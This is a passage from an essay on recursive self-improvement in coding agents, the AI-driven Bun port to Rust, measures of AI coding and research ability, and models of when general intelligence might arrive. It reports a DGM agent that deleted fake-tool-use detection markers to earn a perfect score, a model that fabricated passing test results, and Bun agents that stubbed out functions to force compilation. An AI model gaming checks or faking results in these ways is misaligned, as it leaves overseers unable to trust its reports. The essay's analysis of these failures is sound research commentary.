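### Editing the improvement procedure

DGM's agents could rewrite their tools but not the step that decided what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026, revised November) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the task and the other edits the whole program, including itself. This is level three in the household robot example, because the system can change its rules for making changes.

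The system did about as well as DGM on Polyglot, although its starting agent contained nothing designed for coding. It also worked on two other subjects. One was predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. Accuracy on new papers rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing reviewing agent designed by people. The starting score is misleading, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. If the two outcomes were equally common, guessing in the right format would have scored about 50%.

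The other subject was robotics, where the agents wrote reward functions, formulas that score how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing while it learns. They practised on walking forward and then had to write a new function for getting the robot's body as high as possible. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard function that rewarded height directly. The evolved agents usually got the robot to jump, while agents from a version of DGM that people had adapted for the task often got it only to stand tall, but the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

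One experiment tested whether the improvement procedure itself had improved. The researchers took hyperagents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots, froze the part that makes edits, and used it to produce agents that grade solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The original procedure made no progress in 50 attempts, with a median score of zero, while the evolved procedure produced agents that scored 63%. Transferring only the editing part led to a gain of 62 percentage points, compared with 10 for transferring only the task-solving part.

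This is better evidence of learning to improve than anything from Eurisko or AERA. The evolved procedures had started to keep records of scores and notes on what had worked, although nobody had programmed them to. One note described an earlier change that had overcorrected, leaving an agent that accepted 94% of papers, and included a proposal for stricter criteria in the next version.

But the advantage didn't grow in a longer experiment of 200 cycles, in which the editing procedure could keep changing. Systems that began with an evolved hyperagent reached 64%, and those that began from scratch reached 61%, which was not a significant difference. If each improvement in the procedure made further improvements easier, the systems with the head start should have pulled further ahead, but the others nearly caught up. One possible reason is that both were close to the most this model could achieve,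 since a grader designed by people scored 67%. *Hyperagents* says that the results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### Learning from comparisons

DGM and HGM base each edit on one failed attempt by the parent at one task. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM), which gives the parent a second attempt for comparison. Sometimes both attempts are the parent's own, at different tasks, and the parent looks for a weakness they share. At other times the second attempt is another agent's, at the same task. If that agent succeeded, the parent tries to identify what the agent did differently and add that ability to its own code.

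A simple example shows why this should help. Suppose a task depends on five parts of an agent, one of which is faulty. Picking one of the five at random to repair has a 20% chance of choosing the faulty part. If a second task fails because of the same fault and shares only two of those parts, the fault must be in one of those two, so the chance rises to 50%.

Liu and colleagues compared MGM with HGM using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and gave each method 200 task tests and 24 edits. On 60 Polyglot tasks, HGM raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, while MGM raised it to 93.2%. MGM reached 74.6% without its comparisons between agents and 79.7% without those between tasks. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, MGM scored 78.3% and HGM 73.3%, a smaller difference of three tasks. The researchers acknowledge that their budget allowed few repeated runs.

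The MGM agent from the Polyglot run also did better on an unseen benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for HGM's agent.

### When higher scores don't transfer

Ren and colleagues tested transfer more widely and introduced a system, ELITE, which doesn't use task scores to guide its edits. In each round, an agent proposes seven improvements to its code and writes each one as a separate version of itself. It then reads all seven, works out which ideas are compatible, and writes a new version that combines the compatible ones. The table gives average scores over three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DGM and HGM used the SWE-bench Pro tasks during their search, and no system used the other two sets.

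| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

DGM and HGM gained over 26 points on the tasks used to guide them and almost nothing on other tasks. Some of the gains transferred with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. Both systems gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and HGM gained 8 on Polyglot, but each was run only once with that model.

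The original DGM had transferred better, at least from SWE-bench to Polyglot, where its score doubled from 14.2% to 28.9%. Its first agent was much weaker, so it probably had more obvious general faults to fix. Once a scaffold has decent tools, a larger share of the remaining gains may come from adapting to particular tasks. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for agents that prepare training data, similarly cites three papers in which scaffolds tuned on one set of tasks transferred only partly to new ones.

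Some researchers now design the search to reduce overfitting. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes AIDE², a system in which an outer agent rewrites an inner agent's scaffold and keeps only the changes that also work on separate tasks. This should help, though a long search can gradually overfit to the separate tasks as well.

### Scaffold, weights and training code

All the systems described so far in this section rewrite the scaffold but not the model. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* notes that software researchers now commonly call this "recursive self-improvement". That stretches the term, since most of the reasoning happens in the model, which stays the same. An agent could also change the model's weights, or the code that trains them.

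Changing a model's weights is slower and harder to undo, but it can build an improvement into everything the model does. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT published SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. Given a passage of text, the model writes some of the passage's implications and trains on them. The researchers then reward it for material that helps it answer questions without seeing the passage. Its accuracy on these questions rose to 47%, compared with about 33% after training on the passage alone. But as the model made more updates, it tended to forget what it had learned from earlier ones.

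Other researchers let agents judge one another's work. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), the scaffold stays fixed while the model changes over several generations. The stated goal is for each generation's work to be increasingly likely to beat earlier work when a strong external model compares them, so the final comparison depends on a judge that the loop didn't produce.

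An agent that improves training code could benefit every later model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has sped up the code that trains Gemini. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and a database keeps promising versions for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

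The two figures imply that the operation had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even eliminating it would have shortened training by only about 5%. Gemini also powers AlphaEvolve, so the saving feeds back into AlphaEvolve itself, but at 1% a round, halving the training time would take about 70 rounds. Larger savings would have to come from many different parts of the code.

Anthropic's results look far more dramatic. The company gives its models a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors and asks them to make the program run faster, which requires knowledge of how training works. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

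But it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its main models 52 times faster. A small program that nobody has optimised has many inefficiencies that are easy to fix, while engineers have already spent years removing them from large-scale training code. The later models did better at the task because they had new weights, not because they rewrote themselves during it. Those weights came from Anthropic's researchers, data and computers, with growing help from earlier models. The task doesn't measure how much that help speeds up AI research as a whole.

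A fully self-improving agent would rewrite its training code, train a new model with it, and use that model for the next round. Zhang and colleagues said that DGM could in principle do this but left it for future work because training is expensive. Testing one scaffold takes minutes or hours, whereas testing a change to a large model's training can take weeks. Researchers can try changes on small models first, but some changes that work on small models don't work on large ones.

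### What fixed weights allow

An agent with fixed weights can still improve a lot by using its model better. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts and can recognise a correct solution. With five independent attempts, it will succeed 83% of the time. If its chance on each attempt is one in a million, five attempts hardly help. A scaffold can also break a hard problem into easier steps, give the model a calculator or let it look things up, but the model still has to carry out the steps and use the tools well.

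A bad scaffold can hide much of a model's ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new weights didn't help in DGM's original scaffold, where it scored 19%, but it scored 59.5% in the evolved one. Later results show the value of better weights. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 68.3% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks before any evolution, while DGM's best agent had reached 50% on that benchmark after 80 cycles of editing. The starting scaffolds may have differed, and the newer model had more opportunity to see the answers in training, but new weights seem to have achieved at least as much as the edits.

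The model's weights also limit the quality of its edits. Liu and colleagues warn that a model which is good at coding but weaker at general reasoning may be worse at improving itself, because it has to work out from a log why it failed.

### Whether the gains level off

Ren and colleagues followed one ELITE run closely. The first change the system accepted raised the score from 60% to 81.7%, about four-fifths of the total improvement. The next four together added only 5 points, and two of them made the agent worse.

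Another, less lopsided run started with Claude Opus 5.5 and mini-swe-agent, a well-established scaffold. The score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted change, 80% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. An agent can evidently keep finding improvements for several rounds, but six changes are too few to show whether a sixtieth would still help.

Benchmarks make the question harder to answer because no score can exceed 100%. An agent that rises from 60% to 87% and then slows down may no longer be finding useful changes to its code, or it may have few solvable tasks left. To demonstrate open-ended growth, researchers would have to keep supplying harder tasks and show that later rounds of editing achieve as much as earlier ones with the same resources, which none of these experiments does.

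Liu and colleagues assume a limit in their mathematical model of the process. They represent a scaffold as a list of features, each right or wrong, and count how many are still wrong. Progress slows as wrong features become rarer and stops when none are left. This may be a fair description of tuning a scaffold around one language model, but it would poorly describe a system that could keep inventing new kinds of feature, as Yudkowsky hoped a seed AI would.

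### Who decides what counts as an improvement

The DGM paper gives an example of a score that rose without the ability it was meant to measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a made-up tool command and result, such as a report that every test had passed, without running anything. DGM had to evolve an agent that didn't do this.

To detect faked tool use, the software added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted that as faking. One agent soon earned a perfect score of 2.0 by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model still faked tool use, but the scoring program could no longer detect it. Another agent made some real progress and scored 1.67, so selecting agents by score alone would have favoured the one that cheated.

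Agents cheated less often when Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring code from them, but hiding it didn't eliminate the problem. Eurisko, a far less intelligent program, had a similar problem forty years earlier, when one of its heuristics added its own name to every promising discovery. A more capable agent should be better at finding both honest improvements and gaps in the test.

ELITE may not escape this dependence, but it avoids tuning itself to one benchmark because it ignores task scores. In another version, Ren and colleagues instead picked the best of the seven variants by its score on SWE-bench Pro tasks. The single run of that version reached 91.7% on that benchmark but only 62% on Polyglot, slightly below the starting agent.

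But ELITE still relies on checks that people wrote. Before accepting a new version, a program verifies that the version runs, calls its tools in the right format, and has a working main procedure. When Ren and colleagues removed these checks, the average score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, no better than at the start, and the average on Polyglot fell from 64% to 45.3%. Even with these simple checks, the system cannot directly detect when a version that runs properly has become worse at its tasks.

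Some researchers let the evaluator change as well. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, published in June 2026, the criteria for judging agents evolve along with the agents. This could keep the tests challenging, but either the agents or people must decide whether a new criterion is better than the old one. Agents may come to prefer criteria that they find easy to satisfy, and if people decide, the system still depends on an outside evaluator.

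### What self-editing alone can't add

Some limits from computer science apply no matter how good the model is. The first is that self-editing doesn't expand the set of problems a program can solve in principle. A fixed program can read another program as data and carry out its instructions, as the Python interpreter does, so it can imitate a self-modifying program, including its edits. The edits may make the program enormously faster, which matters a great deal in practice, but some fixed program could eventually compute the same answers.

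A second limit concerns information. Imagine an agent that edits itself repeatedly with no input from outside. Anyone who had the first version could get the nth by running it and waiting. So, using L for description length,

L(version n) ≤ L(version 1) + L(outside input) + L(n) + c

Here c is a small constant, and L(n) is the length of the number n, only a few dozen bits even for the millionth version. Nearly all further information must come from outside, through test results, data or random choices. A coding agent starts with a great deal of information because version 1 includes the language model's weights.

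DGM's test scores contained little information. Sixty pass-or-fail results carry at most 60 bits, so 80 agents with 60 tests each would yield at most 4,800 bits, or 600 bytes. The logs of failed attempts contained much more, which is one reason a model that can read them learns faster than a search that uses only scores.

The formula limits a closed system's information, but the system can still gain ability through computation. AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman play in chess by computation alone, starting from rules that fit on a page. A closed system could similarly work out a great deal of mathematics, or faster ways to run its own code. It would have to run experiments or ask people to learn facts that don't follow from what it already has, such as how a new drug affects the liver or what a particular customer wants.

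The third limit is that no evaluator can be right about every edit an agent might make. This follows from Henry Rice's proof in the 1950s that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behaviour. An agent can still make progress by accepting only changes it can verify, but it will then miss some good ones. If it relies on tests instead, as all the systems here that use benchmark scores do, it will sometimes accept bad changes.

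## Whether machines can write and maintain software at industrial size

If a mind needs a hundred million lines of ordinary code, a machine could write them without modifying its own code, because the program that does the writing can be separate from the program it produces. The earlier estimate of 300,000 person-years for a system of that size assumed human programmers. If coding agents can do most of that work and maintain the system, size is no longer much of an obstacle, even if self-modification makes little progress.

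### The port of Bun

Bun is a toolkit for running, packaging and testing programs in JavaScript, the main language of web pages. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, in the programming language Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it to run its coding agent, Claude Code. In May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into another language, Rust, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). With one engineer in charge, about 50 automated workflows finished the translation in 11 days.

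Sumner wanted to get rid of memory errors. A Zig programmer has to make sure the program releases each piece of memory exactly once. If the program doesn't release memory it has finished using, its memory use keeps growing, and if it releases the same piece twice, it can crash. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would use memory after releasing it.

The work went like this:

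1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to turn each Zig pattern into Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data.
2. They tried the method on three of the 1,448 files.
3. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for faults in it, without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Another agent made the corrections. At their fastest, the agents produced about 1,300 lines a minute, and none of it worked yet.
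4. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which 64 copies of Claude divided up and fixed.
5. The agents ran Bun's existing tests and fixed what failed. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the port into the main version of Bun on 14 May, once every test passed on all six platforms.

Sumner mostly corrected the workflows and left the code to the agents. When he asked them to get everything to compile, for example, they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

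The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that the work would have taken three engineers who knew the code well a year, which puts the agents' cost at about $55,000 per person-year of work. His account calls for caution because he works for the company that sells the agents, but outsiders can check much of it. In July, for example, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code.

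Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* pointed out that Claude Code runs on Bun, so the agents were rewriting software that their own scaffold runs on. This was a modest step toward an idea Lanier had mocked, a neural network that rewrites its own operating system. But a person chose and supervised the project, and the model's weights did not change.

### What the agents had to work from

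Translating half a million lines of code is much easier than deciding what the code should do. Boehm's formula for complex systems gives about 560 person-years for writing that much code from scratch. That is surely too high for Bun, which a small team had built in five years, but even that team's work took far more than the three person-years Sumner estimated for a translation by hand. The Zig files already contained the design, so an agent could translate a file without working out what it was for.

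The agents also had an excellent evaluator. Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on the old version and the new one. On Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million separate checks. Cyc's staff never had such a clear measure of how much work was left.

An existing program can serve as an evaluator even where nobody has written a test, because developers can run it alongside the new version and compare the results. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced a port of another program, Microsoft's type checker for TypeScript, which looks for certain mistakes in code before the code runs. Whether a person or a machine wrote the port, the developers checked it against 51,210 standard tests, all of which it passed, and compared its error messages with the original's on 72 deliberately misconfigured projects.

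The software developer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks people undervalue the Bun port when they call it simple because the agents had an old version to compare against. He argues that anyone who can build a system to check the results, and give proper direction, can get AI to produce highly complex software. This seems right, but for many programs the checking system is the hard part, because its builders have to know what the program should do in every case that matters.

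In an earlier project, agents had no existing program to translate. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported in February 2026 that 16 copies of Claude had written a C compiler of about 100,000 lines for around $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel. The agents still had a precise target, because C has a written standard and large sets of tests, and they could compare their results with those of an established compiler. Carlini found that the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's ability, and that new features and fixes often broke working features.

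### Defects and upkeep

Although the port passed the tests, Sumner listed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and said that his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both carried out a step and checked that it had succeeded. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users get, so it left out the step as well. Another regression came from a temporary number that an agent had put in, which cut how many file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects.

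Techzine reported complaints that the developers had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass, and that users were finding bugs the Zig version didn't have. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that doesn't rule out altering them. Altering a test can be justified. For example, an old test expected Bun to give up on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and the Rust version failed because it read the file successfully.

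The port also took much longer to release than to write. Sumner had announced version 1.4 for 7 July, but it came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Meanwhile, agents kept opening pull requests, which are proposed changes that a person or program must accept before they become part of the software. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. By August the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests from all sources, according to Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. In a single month the bot had made 15,800 changes to the code and Sumner had made 790.

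Lockwood objected that the $165,000 left out everything after the merge, including the computers that ran the tests and the Anthropic employees who worked on the code. If the work had continued to cost $10,000 a day, he suggested, the total would have been close to $800,000 by late July. That figure is a guess, and some of the money would have paid for new features. But if it were right, each person-year would have cost around $270,000, about what a good American engineer costs, and the main saving would have been time.

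Results since then have been fairly good. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, tested the old and new versions with the same script. The old version used more than 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 repetitions, while the new one stayed below 120 megabytes for 4,096. The Bun team counted over 2,900 issues fixed between versions 1.3 and 1.4 (2026), and version 1.4.1 fixed another 202. These counts include both old and new faults, so they don't measure how many the port introduced.

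Piirainen doubted that the port had achieved its purpose of memory safety. About 4% of the Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks. Sumner expects that share to fall as his team reworks the code. He kept the translation close to the original so that people who understood the Zig version would understand the Rust one. That makes the port a limited test of maintenance, because the team began with years of knowledge about how the program worked. Nobody had such knowledge of Carlini's compiler, and Lockwood noted that by July 2026 it had gone months without a change.

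### How much code AI writes

AI companies say that machines now write most of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Google says that 75% of its new code is AI-generated.

Such figures depend heavily on what the company counts. In June 2024, Google researchers reported that AI was completing 50% of code characters, not counting text that programmers pasted in. Four months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated just over a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The share can't have halved in four months, so the two figures must have measured different things.

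Nobody outside these companies has audited their figures, but researchers can examine public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for signs of AI in code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and found them in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period it covered. The true share is higher because the method misses AI code that carries no identifying mark.

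| Where | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | merged code that Claude wrote | over 80% |
| Google, 2026 | new code that AI generated | 75% |
| 224 organisations | public pull requests with traceable AI use | 17% |

These percentages don't measure how much of the thinking the machines did. If an engineer spends a day deciding what a function should do and Claude then writes it in a minute, Claude is still credited with 100% of the code. Anthropic also estimated that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make that estimate, so it needs outside checks even more than the count of code does.

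### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures how long a job an agent can complete without help. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long skilled people take to do them. It then gives the tasks to an agent and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the agent succeeds half the time), and k describes how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

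| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first three values are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR's correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR warned in May that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the values after Opus 4.6 in the table are only lower bounds. Estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from three to about four months.

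An agent that fails half the time isn't much use without supervision, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. In November 2025, using an earlier set of tasks, it estimated that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points give a k of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That figure is too far from the data to trust, but it illustrates how a model with a long 50% horizon can still fail on much shorter tasks. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months.

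Sumner's estimate of three person-years is roughly 6,000 hours of work, hundreds of times longer than any horizon METR can measure. The agents managed it because each had only a small part to do and something checked the result. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step job right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole job without a mistake only 11% of the time. If a test catches every failure and the agent can make up to five independent attempts at each step, the figure rises to 99.7%. Good tests can therefore make up for a short horizon, provided someone has divided the job into steps.

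METR's own tasks are self-contained, and a program can grade most of them. Work in a real company often depends on what colleagues want or how an old system behaves, so a time horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean an agent can replace a programmer for a day and a half.

### Review becomes the limit

The best evidence from inside a company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a medium-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer had announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm did not limit what its developers could spend on AI tools.

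The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month before the announcement and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after adopting AI with how co-workers' output changed over the same months. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of which could have been due to chance. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers hadn't reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

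Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. An earlier METR trial found that experienced developers took 19% longer on mature open-source projects with AI tools from early 2025. Very large programs tend to contain a lot of old code, so the results for older code matter more for industrial software than the overall average does.

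Reviewers couldn't keep up with the extra code. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to review.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

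The firm therefore kept up mainly by having people examine less of the code. The code's quality didn't obviously suffer. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But He and colleagues warn that these short-term measures miss faults nobody has found yet and code that works now but will be difficult to change.

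Public projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people were usually less likely to review AI pull requests than other pull requests, by a median of 8 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat its code.

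### Products and research results

More code doesn't necessarily lead to more software that people use. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan reported their results in September 2026, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

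Brooks's distinction between accidental and essential difficulties can help interpret these numbers. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and sped up nothing else, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been about 36% of the work behind each one. This is a rough illustration, since 180% is the top of the range and writing more code isn't the same as finishing it faster. Still, the figures are what one would expect if most of the work on a product is deciding what to build, checking it and getting it to users. Downloads may have stayed flat simply because people have limited time to try new software.

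Research is a harder test than a port because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the resulting research in both cases. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two cases are a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. But the agents didn't struggle to write the code, which suggests that they are better at carrying out a plan than at choosing a good one.

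### What is left of the argument from size

The Bun port cost about 31 cents per line of Zig, not counting Lockwood's extra costs. At that rate, translating a hundred million lines would cost $31 million. If the cost grew with size as steeply as in Boehm's formula for complex systems, it would be about $88 million, still far less than the salaries for 300,000 person-years. Both figures assume that the program already exists and has good tests, so they cover only the cost of producing code after the decisions behind it have been made. Even so, at these prices the number of lines alone is no longer a serious objection to building a mind out of ordinary software.

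Lanier's complaint about brittleness is also weaker now. Agents can work through 16,000 compiler errors, and the reviewing agents on the Bun port caught real memory bugs before the merge. Review therefore takes less effort too, although the open pull requests at Bun and the thinner human reviews in He and colleagues' study suggest that this effort is falling more slowly than the effort of writing code.

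Allen and Greaves's argument holds up better because it was about understanding. Sumner's agents could read the program they were copying and test the copy against it. The only working example of general intelligence is the human brain, which no one can read that way. There is also no set of 60,000 tests that a program would pass only if it had a mind. A team that wanted to build a mind out of ordinary code would still have to decide what its parts should do, and agents have shown much less ability to make such decisions than to carry them out.

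## What each position implies for when general intelligence arrives

Agents can now write code easily once someone has decided what it should do, so when general intelligence arrives depends on what else is scarce. The four positions differ on what that is and therefore imply different dates.

Lanier, Allen and Greaves thought that people couldn't produce the software. If the only shortage is programmers' time, we can forecast the date by dividing the work by the number of programmers. Boehm's formula gives 300,000 person-years for a hundred million lines, which would take 30,000 programmers ten years, or one year if agents did nine-tenths of the work. But Allen and Greaves worried more about a lack of understanding, and nobody knows how much is missing. On their view, making code easier to produce hardly changes the date. They would have reason to expect an earlier date if agents began making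 good design decisions on open-ended projects, or if neuroscientists explained how some large part of cognition works.

People who hope for a seed program should expect little progress until someone finds one, and a great deal after that. The most relevant evidence for them comes from experiments with self-editing agents. A long run whose gains didn't level off would be a good reason to expect an earlier date. Runs whose gains slow down after a few rounds are only weak evidence for a later one, because those agents couldn't change their models' weights.

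Computing power and data are easier to forecast because both follow measured trends. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute (the computation used to train it) grows by a factor of 2.7. Developers have increased training compute by a factor of 4 or 5 a year since 2010. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these suggest a gain of

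6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3) ≈ 17 points a year

Epoch AI's own figure, from September 2026, is 14 points a year. If training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would add only about 7, so any given score would take more than twice as long to reach. If computing power is the main shortage, as some believe, then the timing of general intelligence depends on money, electricity and politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The weakness of this forecast is that nobody knows what score a general intelligence would get.

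Zador and Marcus think we lack knowledge of innate structure. If people have to work out that structure by studying brains, the arrival of general intelligence depends on neuroscience and is probably late. If training can find it, as in the experiments from Zador's group, we instead lack computing power and good tests. The best evidence would be a machine that learns from as little experience as an animal does, such as a robot that masters a new tool in an afternoon. If the machine began with random weights, its success would seriously weaken Zador's position. If it worked only because researchers had copied wiring rules from a brain, the date would depend on how many more rules they needed.

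### One missing idea or ten

Byrnes thinks researchers have yet to discover one fairly simple learning method. If they had a 3% chance of finding it each year, the chance of finding it within t years would be 1 − 0.97ᵗ. Marcus listed ten things that a mind might need from the start. If each required a separate discovery of the same difficulty, and different teams looked for all ten at once, the chance of having them all within t years would be (1 − 0.97ᵗ)¹⁰.

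| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery | 3.5 years | 23 years | 76 years |
| Ten discoveries, all necessary | 52 years | 89 years | 150 years |

Someone who believes a single method is missing should therefore give a very wide range of dates, from a few years to most of a century. If many methods are missing, an early date is very unlikely, because the work isn't finished until the last one is discovered. The 3% is only an illustration, but a different figure would multiply the waiting times in both rows by the same factor.

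Carmack's bet that fewer than six ideas were missing lies between these cases. If five were missing and all were necessary, his 55 to 60% chance of "signs of life" by 2030 implied that each had about a 25% chance of being found in any given year. So he must have thought the ideas were easy to find, or expected signs of life before all of them were found.

### The software feedback loop

All these dates would come sooner if AI systems did the research. The standard model of what would happen next is in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought. Eth and Davidson assume that AI can do everything human AI researchers do at a computer, and that the number and quality of chips stay fixed. Only software improves, and they count algorithms, training data and scaffolds as software.

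They count software as twice as good when the same chips can do twice as much research with it. The gain could come from running more copies of the AI or from making each copy better. They then define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. The rest follows in a few steps:

1. Doubling software once takes 1/r doublings of total effort, which multiplies the total by 2^(1/r).
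2. Since the total grows by the same factor every time, each software doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the AI researchers get through twice as much work per day.
4. Time is effort divided by the rate of work, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times the effort of the last, so a workforce that is twice as productive needs 1.35 times as long. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes only 1.78 times the effort, and the same workforce needs 0.89 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

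| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | five doublings in ten months, then ever slower |
| 1 | 1.00 | twelve doublings a year |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | nine doublings in six months, and no limit after nine months |
| 3 | 0.63 | no limit after less than three months |

Unlimited growth is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. For example, signals take time to cross a chip, and a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of programs. Nobody knows whether such limits lie just above human ability or far beyond it.

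Progress could be fast even if r is below 1. If r is 0.7, software would become about 30 times better in the first year, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from hardware and software together.

The model begins with systems that can already do all AI research, so it mostly describes what happens after something close to general intelligence arrives. It bears on the arrival date only if machines can automate AI research before they can do most other work. Yudkowsky expected roughly this order, predicting that an AI would become good at programming first.

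### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. Most of the figures Eth and Davidson use come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
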